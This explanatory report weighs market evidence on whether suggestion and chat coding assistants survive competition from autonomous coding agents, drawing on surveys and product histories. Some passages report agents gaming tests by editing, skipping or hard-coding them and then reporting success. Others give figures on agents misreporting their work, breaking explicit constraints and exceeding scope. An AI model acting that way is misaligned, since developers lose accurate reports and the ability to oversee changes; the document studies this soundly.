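# Do suggestion-only and chat-only coding assistants survive competition with autonomous coding agents? The market evidence

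## Three kinds of coding tool and what it means for one to survive

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, to help people write software. There are three kinds. A suggestion tool proposes the next edit or code at the cursor, and changes nothing until the developer accepts. A chat assistant answers questions and writes code in a conversation, and the developer puts that code into the project. A coding agent plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it reports that the task is done. Suggestion tools and chat assistants are called constrained assistants because they cannot act on a project without a human decision at each step.

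Agents reached the market last. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of public software projects, found extremely little use of agents in 2024 and dates the first agent-like functions in two established products, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor, to 2025. Since then, tools that do less on their own have had to compete with tools that do more. Whether they can survive depends on how the tools work, what holds them back, and what counts as survival.

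### How each kind works

A suggestion tool runs while the developer types. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, the software gathers the code around the cursor, adds snippets from other open files, and sends it all to the model as a prompt (the model's text input). The model returns only a proposed edit, because the software restricts it to predicting the next edit within a defined window. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes two forms the proposal can take on screen. Dimmed "ghost text" completes a line or block at the cursor, while a "next edit" suggestion appears elsewhere in the file, for instance in code that still uses a function's old form. The developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or Escape to dismiss it. Each suggestion takes one call to the model.

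With a chat assistant, the developer writes a question, the software adds context such as open files and the earlier conversation, and the model returns an explanation or code. In the simplest case, each turn takes one model call. The boundary is easiest to see in Copilot Chat for Windows Terminal, where, according to GitHub's *Application card* for the product, the developer must click to insert a suggested command and then run it by hand. The word "chat" in a product's name is no longer a reliable guide, though, since Copilot Chat in the main code editors also has an agent mode that edits files and runs commands.

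An agent makes many model calls for one request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. Codex sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, such as a command for running programs. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a final message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one.

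A chat assistant and an agent can use the same model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a model without tools can only respond with text; the surrounding program turns it into an agent. A vendor with a chat product therefore already has a good part of what it needs to build an agent.

Records of real sessions show roughly how much an agent does between one human message and the next. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers, with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine tool calls per prompt. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for nearly an hour. The agents rarely asked for clarification, and developers interrupted them in 4.5 percent of turns.

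Agents also differ in whether the developer watches them work. A supervised agent works while the developer watches, and asks approval for some or all actions. Copilot's command-line agent, for example, asks permission before it modifies a file or runs a command, according to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents. A background agent works on its own, usually on a remote machine, and returns finished work for review. The Copilot cloud agent takes a task from a written issue, works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project. Agent mode in the editor, by contrast, changes files directly on the developer's machine, as GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* notes.

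### One failing test, three tools

Suppose a shop's software has a function that should take a percentage off a price. A test, a small program that runs the function and checks the result, supplies a price of 200 and a discount of 10 percent. The result should be 180, but the function returns 190 because it subtracts 10 instead of 10 percent. A human decision here means any point where the work stops until the developer does something.

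With a suggestion tool, the developer runs the test, finds the faulty line, accepts the correction the tool suggests there, runs the test again and keeps the change. The developer makes five decisions and diagnoses the fault without the tool's help.

With a chat assistant, the developer runs the test, pastes the error and the function into the conversation, copies the corrected line back into the file, runs the test again and keeps the change. That is also five steps, but the model diagnoses the problem. If the first answer is wrong, the developer needs three more steps to ask again, copy the new answer and rerun the test.

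Anthropic uses the same task to illustrate its agent, Claude Code, and breaks it into six steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit, and run the tests again. The first test run returns the error output, so the task takes about five tool calls, and six model calls if the model requests the tools one at a time. The number of human decisions depends on the permission mode. Manual mode requires approval for file edits and shell commands, so the developer approves the first test run, the edit and the second test run. The initial request and the decision to keep the result bring the total to five. A background agent needs two human decisions, one to assign the task and one to merge the pull request.

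| Tool | Model calls | Human decisions | Who finds the fault | What can go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion tool | 1 | 5 | Developer | The line looks right but fails in cases the test does not cover |
| Chat assistant | 1 | 5 | Model, from what the developer supplied | The fix conflicts with code outside the conversation |
| Supervised agent, Manual mode | About 6 | 5 | Model | The developer approves an edit without checking the reasoning behind it |
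| Background agent | About 6 | 2 | Model | The test passes although the fault remains |

A chat assistant differs from a closely supervised agent in what the person decides, not in how many decisions they make. Someone using chat chooses the next step, while someone supervising an agent approves or refuses a step the model has already chosen. Supervising is less work and arguably gives the person less control.

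The tools also make different kinds of errors. GitHub warns that suggested code can look valid but be wrong in syntax or meaning, and Microsoft adds that suggestions can repeat mistakes in the surrounding code. If a neighbouring function also subtracts the discount as a plain amount, the suggestion may copy that mistake, but the change is one line long and the developer can see all of it on the screen. A chat answer can be correct for the function in the conversation but wrong for the program, for example if another file already converts the percentage into an amount before calling the function.

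An agent can get a test to pass without fixing the code. *TDFlow* (2025), a paper on agents that write code against tests, lists ways this can happen, including changing the test, disabling it, or writing the expected output directly into the function. In the shop example, the agent could make the test expect 190, mark it as skipped, or have the function return 180 whenever the price is 200. In each case, the test run shows no failures and the agent reports success. A developer could catch any of these within a minute by reading the changed lines, but not by reading only the agent's closing message. The loop has no independent check for this, since according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* it normally stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context.

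Inaccurate reports of this general kind are common among the failures developers notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real agent sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33 percent of these episodes, misreported its own work in 22.58 percent, and gone beyond the stated scope in 10.20 percent. In 90.50 percent of the episodes, the failure wasted effort and reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage. The method misses errors that nobody objected to, which are the kind that matters for background agents.

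People control a background agent almost entirely by reviewing its pull requests. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 agent pull requests dating up to August 2025 and found that developers accepted 74.1 percent, on average, without modification. Occasional contributors were more likely than a project's core developers to merge without running any automated checks. An unmodified merge may mean that the work was good or that nobody reviewed it carefully, and the 74.1 percent figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

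### What holds a tool back

A tool may leave decisions to people for any of three reasons, and they have different consequences for the market.

A tool may be designed so that it cannot act, whatever its settings. A suggestion tool cannot run a test, and no change happens "without deliberate user action", in GitHub's words.

A setting may prevent a tool from acting when it otherwise could, as Manual mode does in Claude Code. Claude Code also has a mode that edits files without asking, a mode that only plans, and an automatic mode in which a classifier screens most actions and blocks risky ones. The automatic mode is now the usual starting point, and a developer can switch modes with a keystroke.

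An employer's policy may also prevent the use of an agent. GitHub (2025) gave administrators a switch for agent mode in the editor, which had previously been on for everyone, and left it on by default. According to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, an employer can turn off agent mode while keeping chat, and can allow the cloud agent everywhere, nowhere or only in selected parts of the company. GitHub blocks the cloud agent by default for people who hold a licence through their enterprise, until an administrator allows it. A company's policy value for the editor overrides the developer's own setting at every level, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*. However, turning off Copilot's cloud agent does not turn off the Claude and Codex agents that GitHub also offers, which have separate policies.

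Only the design constraint gives a buyer a reason to pay for a constrained product. A company that wants a person to approve every command can buy an agent and restrict it. Demand for control could therefore be strong and rising while the products that offer nothing else go out of business. The distinction also affects how to read behaviour. A developer who uses only chat because the employer has disabled agents reveals the employer's preference and says little about their own. (Some employers care most about where their code goes and who stores it. That is control of data, a separate matter from control over what the tool does.)

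### Four meanings of survival

A suggestion-only or chat-only assistant can survive as an independent company, as a product that people pay for separately, as a feature inside an agent product, or as a way of working in which a human decides each step. It can survive in one of these senses but not in the others.

Imagine a company that sells a suggestion tool for $10 a month and has 50,000 subscribers. Agent vendors then start to include suggestions in their own $20 plans. Subscribers who want an agent now get suggestions with it, so most of them cancel the $10 plan. With 5,000 subscribers left, the company sells itself to an agent vendor, which closes the plan and builds the suggestion model into its own editor. A year later, 300,000 developers accept that model's suggestions every day. The company and its product no longer exist, but the feature has six times as many users as the product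 ever had. Some of those users still work one decision at a time, because they never open the agent or have set it to ask before each edit and command.

Any claim about whether suggestion tools survive has to specify the sense of survival intended. The acquisition shows that they failed in one sense, while the count of accepted suggestions shows that they are doing better than ever in another. Microsoft's documentation already treats suggestions as a feature, one way to work with AI that developers can combine with chat and agents.

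A company can outlive its constrained product by becoming an agent vendor. A feature can remain available after the way of working it supports has faded, if developers leave suggestions switched on but hand most tasks to an agent. That way of working can also continue inside a product built for something else. In 25 percent of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues recorded, the human wrote all the code that went into the project and used the agent to understand code, debug or manage the version history. This resembles using a chat assistant, although the agent may still have run commands without being asked.

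Two more terms describe the forces behind these outcomes. The control premium is the extra amount buyers pay for more control over a tool's actions when the tools are equally capable and cost the same to supply. Competitive pressure is the push on vendors to let their tools act independently because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors whose tools do.

### The kinds of evidence and their biases

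Surveys are the only source that covers all three kinds of tool, and their main weakness is the wording of their questions. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asked developers how often they used AI in four modes: predictive text, chat, "collaborative" use for broad code changes, and agent mode. DORA's *Survey Questions* defines agent mode as AI "autonomously operating in the background, possibly making changes without direct oversight". A developer who works with an agent all day but approves each command could truthfully answer "never". In a survey about "AI agents" that gave no definition, the same person would count as a daily user.

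Usage records avoid the problems of memory and wording, but they cover only people whose activity was logged. The developers in the *SWE-chat* collection work in public repositories (stores of a project's code and history) and chose to install a logging tool. They are early adopters, and about 69 percent of the data comes from Claude Code. Vendors hold far larger records but choose what to publish. Logs from an agent product also exclude people who never installed an agent.

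Traces in public repositories provide much broader evidence. Agents often leave configuration files in a project or sign the changes they make. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such marks and estimated that between 22.20 and 28.66 percent had adopted an agent by February 2026. But code completion leaves no explicit trace, so this method can detect a rise in agents but not a rise or decline in suggestion tools. Developers can also switch the marks off, which lowers the agent count, while a configuration file left over from a brief trial may raise it. Robbes and colleagues think an underestimate is more likely overall. They also expect use to be higher in industry than in open source, where fewer people have an employer who pays for the tools.

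Vendors' asking prices would be the most direct evidence of the control premium if anyone sold the same model with and without a requirement for human approval. But vendors mostly sell bundles, and a $20 plan that includes suggestions, chat and an agent doesn't show a separate price for each. A cheaper plan without an agent is also weak evidence, because it costs less to supply. In the shop example, it needs one model call, while the agent needs six.

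That same ratio distorts estimates of how much money goes to each kind of tool. Under metered billing, customers pay for the tokens (pieces of text) that a model reads and writes, so repairing the same test costs more with an agent than with a chat assistant. Agents' share of spending can therefore far exceed their share of users or of finished work. When customers pay a flat fee for a bundle, the estimator has to assign the whole fee to one category or assume how to divide it.

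## How many developers use suggestions, chat and agents

In mid-2025, about a third of developers used coding agents. A year later most did, though published figures range from just over half to nine in ten, largely because the surveys reached different people, who understood "agent" differently. The same surveys cover suggestion-only and chat-only assistants much less. Using AI without agents has become less common, chat remains common alongside agents, and nobody has measured the use of suggestions well.

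### The spread of agents

Two surveys from mid-2025 give a baseline for agent use. Stack Overflow (2025), an annual survey by the question-and-answer site for programmers, asked whether people used AI agents at work, defined as "autonomous software entities that can operate with minimal to no direct human intervention". Of 31,877 respondents, 30.9 percent used agents at least occasionally and 14.1 percent used them daily. DORA asked about an "agent mode" in which AI works in the background, possibly without oversight. According to TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research*, 61 percent of respondents never used it, so 39 percent did at least sometimes.

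The two surveys ran at about the same time. Waters reported in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* that Stack Overflow collected responses from 29 May to 23 June, and Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that DORA collected its responses from 13 June to 21 July. The surveys also used similar definitions, and their results, 31 and 39 percent, are reasonably close.

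Stack Overflow has measured agent use twice since then. In late April 2026 it ran a short survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports that 59 percent of them used agents at work. Daily use had risen from 14 to 37 percent, according to SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026).

The full 2026 survey was much larger, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66 percent of AI users worked with coding agents and 63 percent with chatbots. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the training company Ardan Labs, reports that 83 percent of respondents use AI. Together, these figures imply that about 55 percent of all respondents use coding agents and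 about 52 percent use chatbots.

The highest figures come from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors and sells a coding agent. In January 2026 it surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers. Its *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that 90 percent regularly used some AI tool at work, and 74 percent had adopted a specialised one, meaning a coding assistant, an AI editor or an agent rather than a general chatbot. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers a second survey, of more than 15,000 developers between May and July, in which 90 percent used agents at least weekly and 68 percent daily.

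The January figure of 90 percent covers developers using any AI tool, while the summer figure of 90 percent covers only those using agents. In January, 74 percent used specialised tools, a category that included agents, so at most 74 percent were using agents then. If the two samples are comparable, agent use grew by at least 16 percentage points in about half a year.

JetBrains took steps to reduce bias in its samples. In January it recruited mostly through Instagram advertisements, used the platform Zhihu in China, and drew about 16 percent of responses from its own research panel. The advertisements did not mention AI, which might otherwise have attracted enthusiasts or sceptics, and most did not mention JetBrains either. It set quotas for each region in proportion to the estimated number of developers there. It then weighted the answers by region, coding experience and familiarity with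 JetBrains products, so that over-represented groups counted for less. It weighted the summer survey by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products.

Weighting corrects only for the traits included in the weights. If people who enjoy AI tools are also more willing to finish a long survey about developer tools, that bias remains.

### Which products gained and lost

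JetBrains asked about individual products in both surveys. These are the shares of professional developers who used each one at work.

| Product | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| JetBrains' own AI tools | 11% | 9% |
| OpenCode (open source) | Not reported | 7% |
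| Antigravity (Google) | 6% | 6% |

The two big gainers, Claude Code and Codex, are primarily agents. Claude Code was also the most-used tool for 31 percent of all developers, or about four in five of those who used it. Copilot and Cursor, which predate agents but now include them, lost ground. Copilot's decline is therefore poor evidence about the use of suggestions, since a developer who left it for Claude Code may have been using Copilot's agent and never its suggestions.

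Claude Code also overtook GitHub Copilot in Stack Overflow's figures. In the April pulse, Copilot led with 61 percent, against 51 percent for Claude Code and 20 percent each for Codex and Cursor. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives 55 percent for Claude Code in the same pulse. In the full 2026 survey, Claude Code led with 66 percent and Copilot had 59 percent.

Stack Overflow's numbers look far higher than JetBrains's, but they are probably percentages of a smaller group. If that group is the people who use coding agents, roughly 36 percent of all respondents use Claude Code and 32 percent use Copilot. The two surveys' figures would then be close for Claude Code but still differ for Copilot.

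### How much of the code agents write

Someone who opens an agent once a week and someone who hands it nearly everything are both weekly users. JetBrains therefore also asked developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month fell into each of three categories. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives these averages:

- about 47 percent fully generated by agents
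- about 38 percent written by the developer with some AI assistance
- about 27 percent written by the developer without AI

The averages add up to 112 percent, partly because JetBrains had respondents choose a range for each category (0, 1–20 percent, 21–40 percent and so on, up to 81–99 and 100) and then replaced each range with its midpoint. If agents wrote 85 percent of a developer's code, and the developer wrote 10 percent with assistance and 5 percent by hand, the midpoints are 90, 10.5 and 10.5, which total 111. The method can also give a total below 100. For a split of 60, 30 and 10, the midpoints total 91.5.

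The ranges cannot explain the whole excess. When a person's true shares are whole numbers that add up to 100, the midpoints never total more than 111.5, and for many splits they total less than 100. An average of 112 therefore means many respondents gave overlapping answers. JetBrains notes that self-reports may be inaccurate, and discarded only the most inconsistent sets of answers, those whose lowest possible total exceeded 150 percent or whose highest possible total fell below 80 percent.

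The categories can overlap, because a function that an agent generates and a developer half rewrites could count as agent-generated or as written with assistance. Scaling the averages to add up to 100 gives about 42 percent by agents, 34 percent with assistance and 24 percent by hand, though this assumes that people overstated all three categories by the same proportion.

JetBrains then sorted developers into groups with a cluster analysis, a statistical method that puts people with similar answers together.

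| Group | Share of developers | Code by agents | Code with assistance | Code by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

The totals exceed 100 percent most in the AI-assisted group, where they reach 120 percent. The difficulty of telling an agent's code from assisted code could explain this, because these developers produce a lot of both.

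Nine developers in ten use an agent every week, but only about three in ten leave most of their coding to one. About 22 percent say that agents generate more than 80 percent of their code. Even among heavy users of Claude Code and Codex, only 46 to 57 percent belong to the agentic group, and the rest still write a good deal of code themselves.

Writing code without AI has shrunk much more than AI-assisted writing. More than half of developers now write less than 20 percent of their code without AI, and one in five writes none that way. Assisted writing, at 38 percent of code, is the closest measure in these surveys of constrained use as a way of working. It is a loose measure because the assistance could come from a suggestion tool, a chat assistant, or an agent that the developer directs closely.

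### What happened to chat

Developers have more often added agents to chat than replaced chat with them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the shares of AI users who worked with coding agents and with chatbots add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent used both. At most 34 percent used a chatbot but no coding agent.

JetBrains found less chat use in January, when 28 percent of developers used ChatGPT's chatbot for coding tasks at work, 8 percent used Gemini and 7 percent used Claude's chatbot. It also found that 90 percent used some AI tool and 74 percent used a specialised one, so roughly 16 percent used AI but no tool made for developers, which mostly means they used only a general chatbot.

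It is hard to tell whether chat use is declining. In DORA's mid-2025 survey, 55 percent of respondents used conversational interfaces, including chat inside the code editor, and 25 percent had AI conversations about coding tasks a few times a day. Stack Overflow's figure a year later was similar, at roughly 52 percent, but it came from a different sample and question. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026), which reports on the State of AI 2026 survey, describes developers moving from copying code in and out of a browser to using agents in the terminal and editor. In that survey, ChatGPT still led in usage, while Claude Code led in positive sentiment. These findings support a shift toward agents but don't show how large it is.

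Developers still use AI for some tasks that chat can handle. According to Ardan Labs, 59.4 percent of respondents in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey use AI for straightforward technical questions, and 49.7 percent use it to understand an unfamiliar codebase. Neither task requires a tool that can edit files. But agents can answer questions too, so this demand does not guarantee that chat-only assistants will survive.

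### Whether suggestion-only use fell

The most direct comparison over time concerns people who use AI but no agents, and one published version of it is wrong. According to the pulse post's text description of a chart comparing 2025 with April 2026, the share of people who used only AI that "is not autonomous" fell from 37 to 16 percent. A fall that large would bear directly on whether suggestion tools can survive.

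The original 2025 results rule it out. 13.8 percent chose the answer "No, I use AI exclusively in copilot/autocomplete mode", and 37.9 percent chose "No, and I don't plan to". Waters reports the same numbers. The chart description gives nearly the same values for 2025 but swaps the labels, with 37 percent for the first answer and 14 percent for the second. It is unreliable elsewhere too, giving Copilot's usage as 41 percent where the text of the post gives 61 percent.

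With the labels corrected, the figure rises from 14 percent in 2025 to 16 percent in April 2026 if the swap affects only the 2025 numbers, or to 21 percent if it affects both years.

The two answers do not show that constrained use held steady, though, because they cover different people. The 2025 answer was only for those who used AI exclusively for completions, while the 2026 answer covered every kind of AI that was not autonomous, including chat. In 2025, a developer who used only ChatGPT had no answer that fitted, and would probably have chosen "No, but I plan to" or "No, and I don't plan to". Many AI users did choose one of those two answers. Among professional developers who already used AI tools that year, 62.7 percent did not use agents, but only 16.3 percent chose the completion-only answer.

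Subtracting agent users from all AI users gives a better estimate. In 2025, 78.5 percent of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI tools and 30.9 percent used agents, so about 48 percent used AI without agents. In the April 2026 pulse survey, 59 percent used agents and some of the rest used no AI, so fewer than 41 percent used AI without agents. In the full 2026 survey, 83 percent used AI and about 55 percent used coding agents, so about 28 percent used only other AI tools.

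The share of developers who use only suggestions or chat fell, perhaps from about half to somewhat over a quarter. Most of those who left that group took up an agent. Total AI use rose only from 79 to 83 percent, far too little for new users to explain the growth in agents.

These results don't show how many developers still accept suggestions. A developer who gives large tasks to an agent and accepts completions during small ones is counted only as an agent user. DORA asked about predictive text separately from the other modes, which is the right way to find out. JetBrains and Stack Overflow give no separate figure for suggestions in their 2026 write-ups.

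### Why 59, 66 and 90 percent can all describe the same year

The results differ partly because the percentages have different bases. The pulse's 59 percent is a share of all respondents, while the full survey's 66 percent is a share of AI users and equals about 55 percent of all respondents, so those two results agree. JetBrains' 90 percent does not agree with either, and the gap is larger than it looks because JetBrains counted only people who used agents every week. Daily use was 40 percent of developers in the pulse and 68 percent in JetBrains' results.

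The samples differ in ways that would produce a gap in this direction. Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. But AI is changing who visits, and in the 2026 survey 64 percent said they came to the site less often for simple questions. The developers who depend most on agents may have the least reason to visit, which would make them less likely to see the survey.

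Agent use also varies by region, so a survey with few East Asian respondents will report less of it even if everyone answers accurately. JetBrains, which set quotas for each region, found that 32 to 35 percent of developers in China, Japan and South Korea generate more than 80 percent of their code with agents, about twice the share in Europe and the UK. None of those three countries is among the ten that Stack Overflow (2025) lists as its largest sources of responses.

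Besides developers, the pulse survey also included students, 38 percent of whom used agents daily, and academic researchers, 28 percent of whom did. It closed before JetBrains began its summer survey, and product shares were changing within months at the time.

The wording of the questions probably matters at least as much as the samples.

| Survey | When | What respondents had in front of them | Result |
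|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual survey | May–June 2025 | Autonomous software that needs little or no human intervention | 31% of respondents |
| DORA | June–July 2025 | AI working in the background, possibly without oversight | 39% at least sometimes |
| Stack Overflow, pulse | April 2026 | "AI agents", with tools that are not autonomous as a separate answer | 59% of respondents |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Agents in any form, local or in the cloud | 90% weekly |
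| Stack Overflow, annual survey | 2026 | A list of kinds of AI tool | 66% of AI users |

The stricter definitions exclude many supervised agents that the looser ones include. JetBrains would count a developer who approves every command in Claude Code as using a local agent, but the same developer could truthfully have answered no when Stack Overflow asked about using agents in 2025.

Some definitions are even looser and include products that are hardly agents. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked people who used or developed agents which "agents, copilots or assistants" they had used. ChatGPT came first with 81.7 percent and GitHub Copilot second with 67.9 percent, while Claude Code had 40.8 percent. In the 2026 survey's chart of where people look for answers, 70 percent chose the option labeled "Ask an AI agent". Only about 55 percent used coding agents, so many respondents must have had a chatbot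 in mind.

The meaning of "copilot" has shifted in the same way. In the 2025 survey, people who did not use agents could choose "copilot/autocomplete mode". In 2026, Stack Overflow lists GitHub Copilot as the second most popular agent. Copilot includes an agent mode, so many of its users may be agent users in the full sense. Others may still use it only for completions, as they always have, but count as agent users because Copilot is now listed as an agent.

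JetBrains' figures are consistent with this too. The shares of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, OpenCode and Antigravity add up to 80 percent, and that sum counts people who use several of them more than once. At least ten points of the 90 percent must therefore come from Copilot, JetBrains' own tools or products too small to list. Some of those people surely run real agents, but the survey doesn't show how many.

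Stack Overflow's latest question has a similar weakness. According to Our World in Data, the 2026 form listed types of AI tool, including coding assistants and chat tools, and respondents marked the ones they used. Stack Overflow also reports a single figure, 73 percent, for daily use of "AI coding assistants/agents". If assistants and agents shared a box on the form, the 66 percent in "coding agents" includes developers who only accept suggestions. The remaining 28 percent would then be mostly people who rely on chat, and the total who rely on either suggestions or chat would be higher.

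Relabeling a suggestion tool as an agent does not add to the traces that agents leave in public code. Robbes and colleagues estimate from these traces that 22 to 29 percent of projects had adopted agents by February 2026. This estimate can't be used to determine whether 59 or 90 percent of developers use agents, because a project with fifty contributors counts as an adopter once a single agent has left a trace. But the same method found hardly any agents in 2024, so the growth in their use is real, even though some of the growth in the surveys may come from relabeling.

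When a survey lists Copilot and similar products as agents, it counts people who use them for suggestions or chat as agent users. Relabelling never causes the opposite error, so these surveys will tend to overstate how far the use of suggestions and chat has fallen. Nobody can calculate by how much until researchers ask about each way of working separately.

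## What happened to companies that sold only suggestions or chat

Seven well-known products, not counting GitHub Copilot and Cursor, began as suggestion tools or chat assistants. By December 2026, four no longer took new customers, two came with agents, and one, Sourcegraph Cody, was available only to enterprises. The suggestions and chat survived much better than the products did, because most of the owners built these features into something larger. This count covers whether each product is still on sale and what comes with it, which is easier to check than how developers use it.

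| Product | Started as | First agent | State in December 2026 | What remains of the suggestions or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kite | Suggestion tool | None | Closed | Open-source code |
| Tabnine | Suggestion tool | November 2025 | Under a new owner, closed to new customers | Both, for existing customers |
| Supermaven | Suggestion tool | By November 2025 | Closed a year after Cursor's maker bought it | Features in Cursor, and free completion for existing users |
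| Codeium, later Windsurf | Suggestion tool | November 2024 | On sale as Devin Desktop, an editor for managing agents | Features of that editor |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer, later Q Developer | Suggestion tool | 2024, as Q Developer | Editor plug-ins closed to new customers, with support ending in April 2027 | Features of Kiro, Amazon's agent product |
| Sourcegraph Cody | Chat and suggestions | By June 2025, in a separate product, Amp | On sale within an enterprise plan | The product itself |
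| JetBrains AI Assistant | Chat and suggestions | 2025, in a companion product, Junie | On sale | Features alongside agents |

None of the seven companies is still an independent business that depends on a suggestion-only or chat-only assistant. The start-ups behind Kite, Tabnine, Supermaven and Codeium did depend on one. Kite closed, and other companies bought the other three. Amazon, Sourcegraph and JetBrains are still in business, but all three had other things to sell.

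None of the seven is still a suggestion-only or chat-only product that anyone can buy separately, though Cody comes close. New buyers can get the suggestions or chat from four of them (Supermaven, Codeium, CodeWhisperer and JetBrains AI Assistant) as features of agent products, and Tabnine's existing customers still have its features in that form. For every product except Kite, at least existing customers can still choose to use only suggestions or chat, but we can't tell from the product histories how many people do.

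### Kite, which closed before agents arrived

Adam Smith founded Kite in San Francisco in 2014. Its software completed code as the developer typed, and ran entirely on the developer's machine. According to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*, the company released its first paid version, Kite Pro, in May 2020 and a version that companies could host themselves in February 2021. Kite stopped work in 2021, and Smith published an explanation of why in November 2022.

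In that post, Kite described a technical failure and a commercial one. The models of the time did not understand how code in one place depends on code elsewhere, and Smith thought a reliable tool might cost more than $100 million to build. Kite also could not make money from its users. With almost no marketing, it had reached 500,000 monthly developers, but they would not pay. Smith concluded that individual developers do not buy tools and that their managers pay only for "discrete new capabilities". Making developers 18 percent faster did not interest managers enough. The company found a possible new direction in code search, but after seven years the team was too tired to pursue it.

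DevClass adds that Kite's free edition included most of its functions, and that platform companies such as Microsoft give developer tools away to promote their platforms. So Kite's experience is weak evidence of what developers would pay for a better suggestion tool with no free equivalent. By the time Smith wrote, GitHub was charging $10 a month for Copilot, according to Silicon Republic's *AI-assisted coding start-up Kite sunsets after failing to take flight* (2022).

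Agents played no part in Kite's failure, but Smith's remark about managers may help explain why later vendors added agents. Taking a task and returning finished work is more obviously a new capability than speeding up typing.

### Supermaven and Codeium, which needed their own editors

Supermaven launched in February 2024 with faster completion that used more of the surrounding code. McKay reports in *Anysphere Acquires Supermaven to Boost Cursor's Capabilities* that its founder, Jacob Jackson, had earlier co-created Tabnine. The company later added chat, and suggestions that could delete code or jump to another place in the file.

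Jackson sold Supermaven to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in November 2024 because he wanted to improve the suggestions. Supermaven said at the time that the extension systems of VS Code and the JetBrains editors were too restrictive for the interface the team wanted. The team had started building its own editor, then decided it could make a more useful product with Cursor.

A year later, Supermaven (2025) announced that the product was closing. Cursor had already taken over some of its features. Neovim and JetBrains users had told the company how much they liked the tool, so it promised to keep giving them free completion "for the foreseeable future". It dropped its agent conversations, which were new and little used. Keeping suggestions and removing the agent reverses the usual pattern, but it is weak evidence against demand for agents because Supermaven sent anyone who wanted one to Cursor.

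Codeium released its first product, an extension for existing editors, in October 2022, according to the company-profile publisher Contrary Research. Millions of developers had used its extensions by November 2024, when it released its own editor, Windsurf. The company's launch text, on hunted.space's *The first agentic IDE that merges AI agents and co-pilots*, says it had been "solely focused" on extensions until that release.

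Windsurf came with an agent called Cascade. In the launch post, which Cognition now hosts, Codeium argued that copilots keep a human involved but generally handle only short tasks, while agents complete larger tasks but sacrifice collaboration. Codeium wanted to offer both in one editor.

Cognition, the maker of the agent Devin, bought Windsurf in July 2025 and renamed it Devin Desktop in June 2026. Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026) describes the new default view, a board where developers manage all their agents. Cognition promises customers that the full editor remains and that "nothing is getting removed". It also expects developers to spend at least 90 percent of their days in Devin Desktop, which it calls a command center for teams of agents. Codeium began as a plug-in, but the old Windsurf plug-in for JetBrains editors is now in maintenance mode, and new versions of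 those editors can break it.

### Amazon replaced one agent product with another

CodeWhisperer began as an autocomplete tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *Amazon CodeWhisperer to Q Developer to Kiro* (Soni, 2026) traces its move to agents through two name changes. Q Developer already had an agent when AWS decided to retire its editor plug-ins. According to Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer*, it could take a written issue and return a pull request.

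In its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*, AWS says it is ending support because it learned over the previous year that the most useful tools "go far beyond code generation and completion". Q Developer's replacement, Kiro, uses written specifications to plan, make and check changes across a whole project. AWS stopped accepting new Q Developer accounts and subscriptions on 15 May 2026, but existing subscribers can still add users.

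AWS also used access to models to move customers to Kiro. On 29 May it withdrew Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from the paid Q Developer plan, and it offers Opus 4.7 only in Kiro. Customers who switch may want the better model rather than more autonomy.

Developers who move from the Q Developer plugins to Kiro will still have inline suggestions, chat and code generation, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*. Q Developer chat will also remain in AWS's web console, Slack and Microsoft Teams.

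### Cody, which Sourcegraph still sells to enterprises

Sourcegraph sells search software for large codebases. Its assistant, Cody, uses that search to find relevant code in a company's repositories before answering a question or making a suggestion. Customers can choose among several models and host them themselves, according to Real Python's *Sourcegraph Cody*.

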